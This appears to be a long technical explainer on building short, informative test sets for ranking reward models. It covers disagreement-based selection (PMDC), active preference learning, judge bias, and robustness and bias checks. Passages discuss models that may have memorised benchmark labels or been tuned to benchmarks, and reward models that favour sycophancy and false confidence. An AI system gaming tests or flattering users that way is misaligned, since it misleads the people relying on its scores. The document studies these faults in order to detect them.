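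Preference pairs make redundancy harder to detect because guessing succeeds half the time. Suppose two questions test the same skill, and half of the reward models have it and get both right, while the other half guess on each question independently. If guesses always failed, the results on the two questions would be identical, with a correlation of 1. With a 25% chance of guessing correctly, the correlation is 0.6, and with a 50% chance it is only 0.33. A redundancy threshold taken from a test with four answer choices would therefore miss many pairs that test the same skill. But the second pair is also less wasteful here, because half of the models that guessed correctly on the first will get the second wrong.

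Text similarity is a poor guide to redundancy too. A text-based filter would probably treat most of RM-Bench's nine comparisons per prompt as repeats, and so remove the contrast between Easy and Hard comparisons that reveals a style bias. It could also miss that two pairs on different topics test the same preference for long answers. A tester who uses embeddings should at least compare how the chosen and rejected answers differ, as well as the prompts' topics.

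A random split of the reward models would also make the check too easy, because many reward models share an underlying language model and some differ only in their training settings. A stricter check would select questions using reward models built on Llama and test those questions on reward models built on Gemma, then do the same with older models for selection and newer ones for testing. The tester can also draw 100 random subsets with the same number of questions per category as the selected test and count how many match it on rank agreement and score error. If many do, a random subset is the better choice, because the usual error bars remain valid for it.

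## Adding new questions where reward models disagree

A tester can also build a short test from new questions, choosing which ones are worth labelling before any are labelled. As in the earlier comparison of two models, only questions that exactly one model gets right help rank them. With preference pairs, these are the pairs where the two models score different answers higher. The tester can find these pairs from the scores alone, and so can screen thousands of unlabelled pairs and pay for labels only where the models disagree.

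In the earlier calculation, where the models disagreed on 10% of the questions, detecting a 3-point difference took about 870 random questions. Only about 87 of those would be disputed, so labeling 87 random disputed pairs is enough to detect the same difference. The reduction in labeling is smaller for questions with one good answer and three bad ones, because two models can pick different answers and both be wrong.

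### Choosing the largest disagreements

*Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions* labels only the pairs on which two reward models disagree most. Its method, PMDC, has six steps.

1. **Prompts.** The researchers pooled prompts from six public benchmarks and rewrote them into more varied and complex versions, so that the reward models were less likely to have met them in training. They then drew 1,000 at random.
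2. **Answers.** For each prompt, five language models out of a pool of 20 wrote one answer each. That gives 5,000 answers and 10,000 possible pairs.
3. **Scores.** Ten reward models scored every answer. Their scales differ, so the researchers rescaled each model's scores to run from 0 to 1: s′ = (s − lowest) / (highest − lowest), where the lowest and highest are that model's extremes over the whole data set.
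4. **Selection.** For every two reward models A and B, they calculated the discrepancy on each pair of answers and kept the ten pairs with the largest values. Ten reward models form 45 such contests, so this gives 450 questions.
5. **Labels.** Claude Sonnet 4, an Anthropic model, served as the oracle, the judge whose verdict counts as the right answer. A reward model wins a question only if it agrees with the oracle and its opponent does not.
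6. **Ranking.** The Bradley–Terry formula turns the wins into one score per reward model.

The discrepancy in step 4 is

| [s′_A(a₁) − s′_A(a₂)] − [s′_B(a₁) − s′_B(a₂)] |

where a₁ and a₂ are the two answers. Three invented pairs show which questions it favours. A positive gap means that the model prefers the first answer.

| Pair | A's gap | B's gap | Discrepancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.50 | −0.30 | 0.80 |
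| 2 | +0.70 | +0.10 | 0.60 |
| 3 | +0.02 | −0.02 | 0.04 |

PMDC takes pair 1 first and pair 2 next, although both models prefer the same answer in pair 2, so its label cannot distinguish them. The label for pair 3 would distinguish them, but PMDC takes that pair last. Skipping pairs like pair 3 may be reasonable, since two answers that both models score almost equally may be so similar that the oracle's choice is nearly random. A tester who adopts the method should still drop the pairs on which the models agree before looking for the largest discrepancies.

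### The resulting ranking

| Reward model | Bradley–Terry score | Agreement with the oracle |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 2.488 | 91.6% |
| QRM-Gemma-2-27B | 1.271 | 74.8% |
| Reward-Model-Mistral-7B-instruct-unified | 0.753 | 65.3% |
| URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B | 0.065 | 49.9% |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 0.000 | 48.3% |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | −0.185 | 44.1% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | −0.455 | 37.6% |
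| Reward-Model-Deberta-v3-large-v2 | −0.507 | 36.7% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.2-3B | −1.007 | 26.0% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | −1.059 | 24.9% |

The top two scores differ by 1.217, and sigmoid(1.217) is about 0.77, so the formula predicts that the top model wins 77% of the questions that count against the second. It predicts 97% against the last-place model, which had the highest average in the RewardBench 2 paper.

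The researchers tested the ranking in three ways. First, they varied the number of questions per contest from 2 to 100. Rankings from five or more questions had a Spearman correlation above 0.95 with the ranking from 100. Second, they compared Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GLM-4-Plus as oracles on 200 of the disputed pairs. The oracles agreed with one another on 94.5 to 96% of the pairs, and with the majority of three human researchers on 92.5 to 94.5%. Third, they repeated the procedure five times with new samples of prompts and language models, and most reward models kept the same rank or moved by one place. When they chose ten random pairs per contest instead, the ranks varied much more between runs.

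This last comparison is the best evidence for the method. It is fair because both approaches use the same number of labels, and PMDC gives more stable ranks than random pairs. The paper also points out that 450 labels are 95.5% fewer than the 10,000 needed to label every pair, but ranking ten models doesn't require labeling every pair.

However, the number of labels it needs rises with the square of the number of models. Forty reward models form 780 contests and need 7,800 labels. Adding an eleventh model to the ten above creates ten new contests and needs only 100 labels.

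### Why the agreement rates average 50%

The ten agreement rates in the table average 49.9%, and they would average close to 50% however good or bad the models were. When two models disagree on a question, one of them agrees with the oracle and the other does not, so each question adds one success and one failure to the table. A rate of 24.9% is well below the 50% a coin would get, but it only shows that the model did poorly relative to the models it disagreed with.

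The rates therefore measure how each model compares with the others in this group. Based on the Bradley–Terry scores, ArmoRM's agreement rate would have been about 41% instead of 48% without the two lowest-ranked models, and about 62% without the three highest-ranked. ArmoRM itself would be the same in each case, so no pass mark on this scale can certify a reward model. The last model's rate of 24.9% also does not mean that it is wrong about three-quarters of ordinary pairs, because PMDC picked its questions for extreme disagreement, and most ordinary pairs are not like that.

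The rates are also imprecise. Each model is tested on about 90 questions, ten in each of nine contests, so a rate near 50% has a standard error of about 5 points. The standard error of the difference between two models is close to 8 points, so a gap of less than about 15 points could be due to chance. The models in fourth to eighth place are within 13.2 points of one another. The top model's 16.8-point lead over the second is clearer.

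The table may be based on more than 90 questions per model. A rate of 91.6% is impossible with exactly 90, since 82 right is 91.1% and 83 right is 92.2%. The researchers mention 4,500 labelled pairs elsewhere, which would match 100 questions per contest. Each model would then meet 900 questions, and the standard error would be below 2 points. But the selection rule allows the same pair of answers to appear in several contests. If a reward model gives one pair an extreme gap, that pair can be among the top ten against all nine opponents, and the model's questions then provide less information than their number suggests.

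### How the scale and the oracle could shift the ranking

Repeating the procedure with new prompts reveals random variation but not bias from the rescaling or the oracle, because both stay the same in every run.

The rescaling depends on each model's lowest and highest scores. Suppose reward model A scores ordinary answers between 0 and 10 but gives one garbled answer −90. Its range is then 100, so a gap of 8 shrinks to 0.08. Model B has no such outlier, so its range is 10 and the same gap becomes 0.8. When the two are compared, the discrepancy depends almost entirely on B, and PMDC selects the pairs about which B is most confident, whichever answer A prefers. If B's most confident judgments are usually right, that one garbled answer among 5,000 lowers A's rank, because A loses most of the questions that count.

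A simple check is to rescale by the standard deviation of each model's gaps instead and see whether the ranking changes. Replacing scores with ranks does not fully solve the problem. In *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, Afrin and Shihab (2026) warn that ranks alone do not make differences comparable between judges, and recommend fitting each judge's scores to a common target on separate data.

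The oracle must pick one of the two answers even if they are equally good, and it is instructed to weigh seven qualities, including accuracy, conciseness and depth. In one published case, the prompt is a question about what happens if one lemming jumps off a cliff. Both answers explain that lemming mass suicide is a myth and that a 1958 Disney film staged it. The reward model preferred the shorter answer, and the oracle preferred the more comprehensive one. The researchers count this as a length bias in the reward model, but it could just as well reflect the oracle's own bias toward longer answers. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) found a preference for verbose answers in 60.1% of its tests of reward models and language-model judges, and a preference for structured answers in 89.5%.

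Claude Sonnet 4 disagreed with the human majority on 5.5% of the pairs checked. If such errors are random, they pull every rate slightly towards 50% without changing the ranking, and a flawless reward model would score about 94.5%. Systematic errors could do more damage. At a 5.5% error rate, the oracle misjudges about 25 of 450 questions, and if all 25 counted against the same model, that model would lose more than a quarter of its 90 questions.

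The high agreement among the three language models is weaker evidence than the human check. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that language models often make the same errors, especially if they are accurate or come from the same developer. Afrin and Shihab prove that random error in a single stronger judge looks exactly like an error shared by all the judges under examination, so one such judge is not enough to detect shared errors. Two reference judges with independent errors make it possible to tell the two apart. They work best if they are different kinds of judge, such as a program that checks mathematical results and a separate language model.

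### Generating answers that a reward model scores wrongly

PMDC can only find errors in answers that a language model happened to write. Pathmanathan and Huang (2026), in *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, instead generate the errors on purpose with REFORM, a method that uses the reward model under test to guide the search for its own mistakes.

The method needs an answer that is clearly good or clearly bad but has the wrong score. To get a good answer with a low score, REFORM starts from a language model trained to give good answers. At each step this model proposes its most likely next tokens, and REFORM picks the one that minimises

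reward of the text so far − α × log(probability of the token)

The second term, weighted by α, keeps the text fluent. For example, a refusal to explain bomb-making that puts "DANGEROUS" and "BOMB" in capitals is still the right response, but the reward model gives it a low score. To get a bad answer with a high score, REFORM uses a language model trained on reversed preferences and picks tokens that raise the reward. In both cases, the reward model's guidance is only approximate because it scores unfinished text but was trained on complete answers.

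A good variant exposes a failure if it scores below the bad answer in the original preference pair, and a bad variant does if it scores above the good one. Pathmanathan and Huang tested REFORM on two data sets about helpfulness and safety, using reward models built on Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 14B. REFORM found failures on good answers more effectively than random edits or a chatbot prompted with a list of relevant attributes, and did about as well as these on bad answers. They also noticed that it exploited weaknesses in other languages in the Qwen model but not in the Mistral one, which a fixed list of attributes could easily have missed.

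They then generated failures for the 5% of training pairs that the reward model already ranked most confidently, added the corrected pairs to the training data and retrained. They tested the retrained model on answers edited by padding them, capitalising or repeating harmful words, or misspelling them. Robustness to these edits improved by 35 to 45% on average, though it declined slightly for capitals. Accuracy on unedited pairs fell from 63.3% to 62.7% on one data set and from 68.8% to 67.0% on the other. With 512 test pairs per set, these drops are three and nine pairs, small enough to be due to chance. Policies trained or filtered with the repaired reward model kept their quality.

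Test designers can use REFORM to find faults in a reward model. Its questions target that one model, so a ranking based on them would be unfair to it unless every candidate had faced an equal search. The labels also need checking, because the method assumes that a language model trained to give good answers keeps doing so while the search pushes it towards odd text. Pathmanathan and Huang used two chatbots to check this and suggest a further round of human labels. REFORM's advantage over PMDC is that it needs only one reward model. If other reward models also fail on the generated pairs, the search has found a shared fault.

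### What active learning suggests about choosing pairs

Researchers who train reward models also want to label informative pairs, an approach called active preference learning. In a Bradley–Terry model with one feature, the information a label gives about the feature's weight follows the earlier formula for a test question. The difference between the two answers on that feature replaces discrimination, and the chance that a labeller prefers the first answer replaces the chance of success. If the weight is 1, the information is 0.06 for a difference of 0.5, 0.42 for a difference of 2, and 0.17 for a difference of 5. Labels for very similar answers give little information about the weight, and labels for very different answers are predictable. *Reviving The Classics* (2025) accordingly recommends pairs with moderate reward differences that also cover a wide range of answers.

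Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, argue that the learner should ask whether it already knows which answer is better. Suppose the estimated reward gap is 3 ± 2 for one pair and 0.2 ± 0.8 for another. The first estimate is less precise, but the whole interval is above zero, so the preferred answer is not in doubt. The second interval runs from −0.6 to 1.0, and a label there could settle the order. Their simple rule therefore picks the pair with the largest value of

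uncertainty of the gap − size of the estimated gap

PMDC looks for large gaps instead because it has a different purpose. Zhao and Jun are training one model, which learns most where it is uncertain. PMDC compares two finished models where they confidently give opposite answers and the tester does not know which is right.

Active selection does not always improve on random selection in training. Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Random Is Hard to Beat*, compared one active method with random selection for training policies of up to 7 billion parameters on freshly generated answers. The active method gave no consistent improvement and took about 20 times as long per training cycle, though it prevented some collapses in the most fragile model. This result does not apply directly to ranking reward models, because a policy can learn something from nearly any random pair, whereas a pair on which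 two reward models agree gives no evidence about which model is better.

Training on PMDC's questions had mixed results too. The researchers fine-tuned a reward model on 4,500 of them and report a gain of 3.1 points on RewardBench 2, but their six subset scores average 56.8% before training and 58.0% after, a gain of 1.2 points. The score on the Focus subset fell by 5.4 points. They did not compare this with training on random pairs. Once a developer has trained a model on these questions, they no longer work as a test for that model.

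### Selection can expose a judge's bias

A judge that is reliable on a reference set can be unreliable on pairs selected for being unusual. Suppose a language-model judge picks the longer answer 10 percentage points too often in chat and 10 points too rarely in code. On a reference set with equal numbers of chat and code pairs, these errors cancel and the judge seems unbiased. If the reward models disagree mostly about chat and the selected set is 80% chat, the judge picks the longer answer 6 points too often overall.

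Du, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges*, prove that selection can have this effect even if the judge passed a calibration check on the reference data. To correct for this, they model the judge's bias alongside human preferences, then choose pairs that reveal the preferences rather than the bias. They tested this method on about 50,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between chatbot answers, with 17 judges and many combinations of human and machine labels. Regret measures how far the policy implied by the learned reward differs from the one implied by human preferences.

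| How the pairs were chosen | Regret (thousandths) | Accuracy on human choices |
|---|---|---|
| No new labels | 8.86 | 57.8% |
| Least certain pairs | 13.42 | 57.1% |
| Random pairs | 4.88 | 58.2% |
| Standard statistical design | 2.45 | 58.2% |
| Du and colleagues' design, ignoring judge bias | 2.81 | 58.2% |
| Du and colleagues' full design | 1.99 | 58.3% |

Accounting for bias lowered regret by 29% compared with the same design without that step, and by 19% compared with the standard design. Choosing the least certain pairs to label was worse than collecting no labels. But the differences in accuracy are tiny, and regret depends on a reference model of human preferences that the researchers fitted themselves. In controlled experiments, the full design also lost its advantage when there was too little earlier data to learn the judge's bias.

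PMDC's human check partly guards against this problem because it used disputed pairs, the kind the oracle had to judge. But another group of reward models will disagree about other things. A tester who reuses the method should have people label a random sample of the newly selected pairs, then compare their labels with the oracle's separately for each subject and for pairs in which one answer is much longer.

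### Faults that every model shares

Disputed questions are efficient for ranking because they leave out every case where the models agree, including the mistakes they share. In the earlier example, four reward models all preferred an answer that recommends giving a child ten times the safe dose of a painkiller. If they prefer it by similar margins, the discrepancy is close to zero and PMDC never sends the pair to the oracle.

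Afrin and Shihab show that no analysis of the scores can get round this. They split each judge's error into a part c that all judges share and a part u that is its own. If the parts are independent and there are J judges, then

expected disagreement = (J − 1)/J × variance of u

variance of the average judge's error = variance of c + (variance of u)/J

Suppose ten judges each have an individual error with a variance of 1, plus an error they all share. Their expected disagreement is 0.9 whether the shared error has a variance of 0 or 4, but the variance of their average error is 0.1 in the first case and 4.1 in the second. If every judge gives an answer the same undeserved bonus, its scores are identical to those of an answer that deserves the bonus, so distinguishing the two requires evidence from outside the group.

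Shared errors of this kind are likely, because many reward models learn from similar data. Across the biases in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, the models' preferences conflicted with the human majority in 39.4% of the evaluations, and in more than half of those on vagueness and jargon. *One Bias After Another* (2026) found that the scores of every reward model it tested were weakly but significantly correlated with how closely an answer resembled the style of particular language models. When two reward models share such a preference, questions chosen because the two disagree will tend to miss it, and training a policy on either model can produce the same bad habit, regardless of which ranks higher.

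## Checking what the short test can no longer see

A short test can rank reward models almost as well as a long one but miss faults that the long one would have revealed. Methods that choose questions for ranking remove easy questions, near-repeats and questions with wrong labels. Without those questions, testers may not notice that a new model fails a basic safety requirement, changes its judgments when the wording changes, or agrees with wrong labels because it has learned the test's answers. They should therefore run further checks before relying on a short test.

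| Check | Fault it can catch | Sign of the fault |
|---|---|---|
| Score pairs that have wrong labels | The model has learned the test's labels | It agrees with the wrong labels far more often than similar models do |
| Reword the prompt and both answers | The score depends on wording or layout | Verdicts change although the meaning does not |
| Add padding, a hedge or the user's opinion | A bias that ordinary pairs do not isolate | A wrong answer starts to win |
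| Run the removed questions on new models | New models lack a skill that all the old ones had | Accuracy on the removed questions is lower than the short test predicts |
| Score a hidden random sample | The developer has tuned the model to the short test | The short-test score rises but the hidden score does not |

Running the removed questions would have exposed model E in the earlier six-question example.

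### Agreement with wrong labels

Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, which Skywork AI released in 2025, had the highest average in the RewardBench 2 paper. But it came last of ten in *Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions*, which tests reward models on pairs where they disagree. Land and Bikel found that on preference questions their method flagged as mislabelled, the model agreed with the label 78% of the time, compared with 38% for its peers.

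A reward model that judges answers better than its peers should agree with wrong labels less often. Random guessing would match only half of the wrong labels on preference pairs. The comparison includes only five other reward models, but the gap is 40 points. On factual multiple-choice tests, no reward model agreed with wrong labels unusually often, so the cause seems specific to preference benchmarks.

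Test questions may have leaked into the training data. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, describe a pool of 40 million preference pairs from more than 40 public sources, of which they used 26 million to train this model. They removed every pair that shared 13 consecutive words with a benchmark prompt. A further check covered shorter matches, down to five words, and included the answers. A language model reviewed the new matches and classified none as a real leak. But a search for matching words can miss paraphrased or translated questions. Outsiders also cannot repeat the search, because Skywork has not released the training data for its V2 models.

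A rough calculation shows how large a leak would have to be. Suppose the model had learned the recorded answers to a share m of the questions and treated the rest as its peers do. Then

0.78 = m + 0.38 × (1 − m)

which gives m ≈ 0.65. About 70% of the flagged preference questions come from RM-Bench, where the model scores 92.8%. If it had learned 65% of the answers there, its accuracy on the remaining questions would be about 80%. That is close to the scores of two related models, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.2-3B (81.1%) and Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B (82.6%). On RewardBench 2, however, the same share would imply an accuracy of only 55% on the remaining questions, while the two related models score 74.7% and 78.2%. A single rate of leakage therefore does not fit both benchmarks. All three models also trained on the same 26 million pairs, so a leak should have helped the Qwen model too, which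 is about the same size.

The developers may instead have tuned the model to the benchmarks without copying any questions. Liu and colleagues tracked benchmark averages while they refined their data, and they advise others to use such scores when deciding whether to buy more data. Such choices can favour whatever raises the scores, including agreement with wrong labels. However, they chose among intermediate models by accuracy on their own human-checked pairs. The model and the benchmark may also share some errors, because Skywork used GPT-4o, among other language models, to label training pairs, and RewardBench 2 used it to grade safety answers.

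The last place in the disagreement test could partly reflect the kinds of answers that test favors. Its paper publishes five example pairs, and the oracle rejects a Skywork V2 model's choice in all of them. None of the five depends on a factual error. In one, both answers give the same ending for a text about aggressive cats, and the oracle prefers the one with the clearer layout. In another, the oracle prefers a bold modern poem for Women's Day, while the Skywork model prefers a rhyming one. A reward model can lose such comparisons and still be good at telling right answers from wrong ones. A shared preference for plain, short answers might also explain why the three V2 models took three of the last four places.

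Liu and colleagues' training results also count against the low ranking. A policy based on Llama-3.1-8B averaged 40.9 on four chat benchmarks when they trained it with the low-ranked model, and 34.4 when they trained it with a later version of the reward model that came first in the disagreement test. With a Qwen policy, the averages were 52.3 and 49.0. The low-ranked model also agreed with 81.2% of human judgments on a private test set, compared with 74.3% for GPT-4o. The developers ran these experiments themselves, and language models grade the chat benchmarks, so independent results would be more convincing.

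Liu and colleagues' paper predates Land and Bikel's audit, so it does not address the 78% finding, and the cause remains unknown. The finding is a good reason to distrust the size of the model's lead on benchmarks, but it does not show that the model performs its task poorly.

Correcting or deleting wrong labels improves the ranking, but the tester can then no longer check whether a model has learned those labels. To keep this check repeatable, the tester should save the mislabelled pairs in a separate file with their original labels. About 30 pairs are enough to detect a 40-point gap between two models, because the standard error of the difference is then at most about 13 points.

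### Rewording a question to test consistency

Measuring consistency requires at least two versions of a question, so a tester who removes near-repeats can no longer measure it. *reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) alters RewardBench's pairs in 28 ways that should not change which answer is better. Some alterations imitate everyday noise, such as typing errors, paraphrases, or translation into Spanish and back. Others follow a template, such as adding ten quotation marks on each side of the prompt and the answers. A third group applies to one subject, such as renaming the variables in Python code.

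The researchers tested seven scalar and three generative reward models, all among the leaders on RewardBench. Both types lost accuracy under the alterations, and some models fell below 50% on the harsher ones. The scalar model with the highest original accuracy lost first place among the seven under 18 of the 28 alterations. In the mathematics pairs, the answer formats give away the right solution, and swapping them lowered accuracy from more than 95% to 73%.

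Wu and colleagues then trained a reward model to give similar scores to an answer and its paraphrase. If s is the score in the training data, y the original answer and y′ the paraphrase, training minimises the average of

(r(y) − s)² + α × (r(y) − r(y′))²

The first term is the usual error, and α sets how heavily training penalises a difference between the two scores. The table compares this model with one trained in the standard way.

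| RewardBench section | Standard, original pairs | Paraphrase-trained, original pairs | Standard, altered pairs | Paraphrase-trained, altered pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6% | 90.5% | 78.3% | 82.6% |
| Chat Hard | 70.6% | 66.4% | 54.1% | 57.7% |
| Safety | 84.6% | 78.9% | 75.3% | 73.1% |
| Reasoning | 86.6% | 84.9% | 65.9% | 69.1% |

The standard model scores higher in all four sections on the original pairs, but the paraphrase-trained model scores higher in three of the four on the altered pairs. A short test that reproduced the RewardBench ranking perfectly would therefore rank the standard model higher. Yet the paraphrase-trained model gave better results when the researchers used it for best-of-64 selection and for choosing answers to train on. The outputs obtained with it won up to 59% of comparisons with those obtained with the standard model. The judge was Llama-3-70B-Instruct,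 which had also written the paraphrases for training, so the comparisons may have been biased towards the paraphrase-trained model.

*SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2024) found a smaller effect with a milder change. The study used an OpenAssistant reward model with 435 million parameters, small by current standards, and a public Anthropic data set of 160,800 preference pairs. A language model rewrote a random 1% of the pairs in a slightly different tone. The reward model's agreement with the human labels fell from 74% to 71%. With about 1,600 pairs, the standard error is about 1.1 points, so the drop is unlikely to be due to chance.

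The researchers tracked five features of the rewritten texts, and only positive tone had a significant effect. The odds that the model would newly disagree with the human label rose by 13% when the chosen answer became less positive and by 12% when the rejected answer became more positive.

A drop in accuracy can greatly understate inconsistency, because some verdicts change from wrong to right. Suppose a model gets 90 of 100 pairs right. After the pairs are reworded, it gets 8 of those 90 wrong but 5 of the other 10 right. Its accuracy drops by only 3 points, although 13 verdicts have changed. A tester should therefore report the share of verdicts that stay the same as well as the drop in accuracy.

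This check needs few new labels, because an altered pair usually keeps its original label. A tester could make ten altered versions of 50 questions from the short test, which adds only 500 pairs, or 1,000 answers, to score. People should read a sample of the paraphrases, since a language model can change the meaning by accident. The altered versions should not count towards the ranking score, because ten results from one question would give it too much weight.

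### Biases that barely change benchmark scores

*One Bias After Another* (2026) tested five reward models for specific biases by changing one feature of an answer or prompt at a time. Three were Skywork V2 models, including the 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The others were a Llama-based model from the Allen Institute for AI and an older DeBERTa model from OpenAssistant.

To test for length bias, the researchers took school mathematics problems and compared a wrong solution with a right one, then with a padded version of the right one. The right solutions averaged 171 words and the padded ones 477. DeBERTa chose the right solution more often when it was padded, while several newer models chose it less often. The researchers suggest that training against a preference for long answers had gone too far.

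All five models also penalised expressions of uncertainty. When a right answer began with "I'm not entirely sure", accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%. When both answers were wrong, the models usually scored the confident one higher. Such a reward model can teach a policy to sound certain when it is not.

To test for sycophancy, the researchers used only questions that the reward model answered correctly on its own. They then added a user's suggested answer to the prompt and measured how often the reward model favored that answer.

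| Reward model | Sided with a wrong suggestion | Sided with a right suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork V2 Qwen3-8B | 24% | 96% |
| Skywork V2 Llama-3.1-8B | 31% | 89% |
| Skywork V2 Qwen3-0.6B | 43% | 84% |
| Allen Institute Llama-3.1-8B | 58% | 99.6% |
| DeBERTa | 63% | 60% |

An ideal model would have 0% in the first column and 100% in the second. The Skywork Llama model beats the Skywork Qwen3-8B model on RewardBench 2 by about 6 points, but does worse in both columns. A filter based on text similarity would probably treat the versions with and without the suggestion as repeats and keep only one. If it kept the version without the suggestion, every model in the table would pass.

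The researchers also tried to remove the biases from the finished models. For uncertainty, they averaged the internal representations of hedged answers and of direct answers, and took the difference as a direction p, scaled to length 1. They then subtracted from each answer's representation h its component along p:

h′ = h − (p · h)p

The model computes its score from h′ instead of h. This reduced the penalty for uncertainty in all five models, and similar corrections reduced length bias and, in some models, a preference for options in certain positions. This approach did not solve sycophancy, because reducing agreement with wrong suggestions also reduced agreement with right ones or had other drawbacks.

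The corrections hardly changed scores on RewardBench 2. The five models averaged 70.1% both before and after the correction for uncertainty, and 69.3% after corrections for all three biases together. The average scores therefore don't show that the models had become less biased. A short test that predicts the RewardBench 2 score can't show this either, however well its designer chose the questions. To find these biases, a tester has to add pairs of responses that differ only in the feature of interest.

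### Moral judgment, safety categories and inherited values

A high average can also hide weakness in one category. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) tested five reward models on safety and ethical reasoning. On Gretel, a set of safety questions, all five scored at least 76% in every risk category, but ArmoRM-8B ranged from 76.4% to 90.5% across categories and Eurus-RM-7B from 76.4% to 92.0%. Four of the five models scored lowest on discrimination against groups of people.

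A test shortened for ranking could keep some questions on discrimination but too few to show the difference between 76.4% and 92.0%. With ten questions per category, the standard error of that difference is about 16 points, as large as the difference itself. With 100 per category, it falls to about 5 points.

On ETHICS, a test of moral judgment, the five models averaged between 70.3% and 75.1%, but their scores on its subsets differed far more. INF-ORM-70B, which has the highest RewardBench score of the five, scored 97.7% on virtue and 94.4% on duties, but 42.1% on utilitarian questions and 48.3% on common-sense morality. InternLM2-7B, which has the second-lowest RewardBench score, was the only model clearly above chance on common-sense morality, at 72.1%.

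The paper attributes the near-chance results on these two subsets to the question format, and warns against interpreting them as differences in ethical judgment. Selecting questions by discrimination would probably remove the common-sense questions, because the model with the best RewardBench score does badly on them. Removing them might be right here, but a real gap in moral judgment would produce the same pattern, so someone has to read the questions first.

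*Probing Preference Representations* presents MRMBench, a benchmark of reward models' internal representations. A short set of preference pairs also cannot replace this benchmark, because a model can rank the pairs correctly while representing some dimensions of preference poorly.

Single-token searches, in which a reward model scores individual tokens as complete answers to a prompt, can reveal differences between reward models that involve no right answer. Christian and colleagues found one such difference, in how the models value "agency" and "communion", which they inherit from the underlying language model. Questions about these values don't fit naturally in an accuracy test. If a tester labelled them anyway, they would separate reward models built on Llama from those built on Gemma rather than good models from bad ones, and pruning for ranking would tend to remove them.

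Revel and colleagues offer another way to find out what a model rewards without deciding which answer is better. They had GPT-4 Turbo mark 19 features of each text, then estimated how much each feature adds to the score:

score = baseline for the prompt + β₁ × feature₁ + β₂ × feature₂ + …

Before training on the Anthropic data, harmlessness lowered the score the OpenAssistant model gave an answer by 0.85 points, other features being equal. After training, harmlessness raised the score by 2.09 points, and the effect of eloquence fell from 1.40 to 0.81. A short test of 50 pairs contains only 100 answers, too few to estimate 19 effects reliably, so this check needs a larger pool. The check doesn't need preference labels, but it does need feature labels, which can vary with the language model that supplies them.

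### Using several sets of questions

Ranking, certifying and finding faults need different questions, so a team can keep a separate set for each purpose. The sizes below are suggestions.

| Set | Contents | When to run it |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking set | 100 to 200 pairs that separate the current candidates, with a fixed number per category | On every checkpoint |
| Must-pass set | Safety questions with clear answers, including easy ones | On every candidate for use |
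| Fault-finding set | Reworded questions, hedges, padding, user suggestions and mislabelled pairs | On the last few candidates |
| Hidden sample | About 1,000 random pairs from the intended use | Once on each finalist |

The ranking set has the most evidence behind it, since many studies show that short tests can rank models in the same order as a long one. Most of those studies used general language-model benchmarks, and reproducing a benchmark's order does not guarantee that the higher-ranked reward model will train a better policy.

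The must-pass set should include dangerous requests that call for refusal and harmless ones that only look dangerous. The team should never remove a question because every model passes it, even though pruning for ranking would remove many such questions. Keeping them is a judgment about risk, and no experiment cited here shows that a must-pass set prevents harmful policies. If a model fails a question, someone should read the question and reject the model if the label is right. A perfect score does not establish a failure rate, because the rule of three applies only to random samples.

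There is good evidence for the faults in the fault-finding set, but how much of each to tolerate is up to the team. A team building a medical assistant might reject a model that sides with users' wrong suggestions 31% of the time, while a team filtering poems might not care.

The hidden sample corrects for luck in the ranking. Suppose 200 checkpoints are equally good and any two disagree on 10% of pairs. On a ranking set of 100 pairs, the highest-scoring checkpoint would be about 6 points above the group's average by luck. Scoring it on a fresh random sample removes this advantage. Choosing the best of five equally good finalists on 1,000 hidden pairs would again favor a lucky checkpoint, but only by about 0.8 points. The people who train the models should not see the hidden pairs or use scores on them to adjust the training.

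The hidden pairs should come from the prompts and answers the reward model will score in use, and people should label them. At the prices given earlier, three labels for each of 1,000 pairs would cost at least $3,000. Liu and colleagues report that their annotation cost much less, $0.10 to $0.70 per pair, with annotators who could use search engines and language models.

The team should also schedule renewals of the questions. Top scores on RewardBench approached the ceiling within nine months, so a review every six months seems reasonable, though no study has established the right interval. An earlier review makes sense if the leading candidates pass more than 90% of the ranking set, if the team adopts a new underlying language model, or if hidden questions leak. At each renewal, the team can move the old hidden pairs into the pool for the ranking set and draw a new hidden sample. It should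 then score a few older reward models on the new questions to avoid mistaking a change in difficulty for a change in quality.
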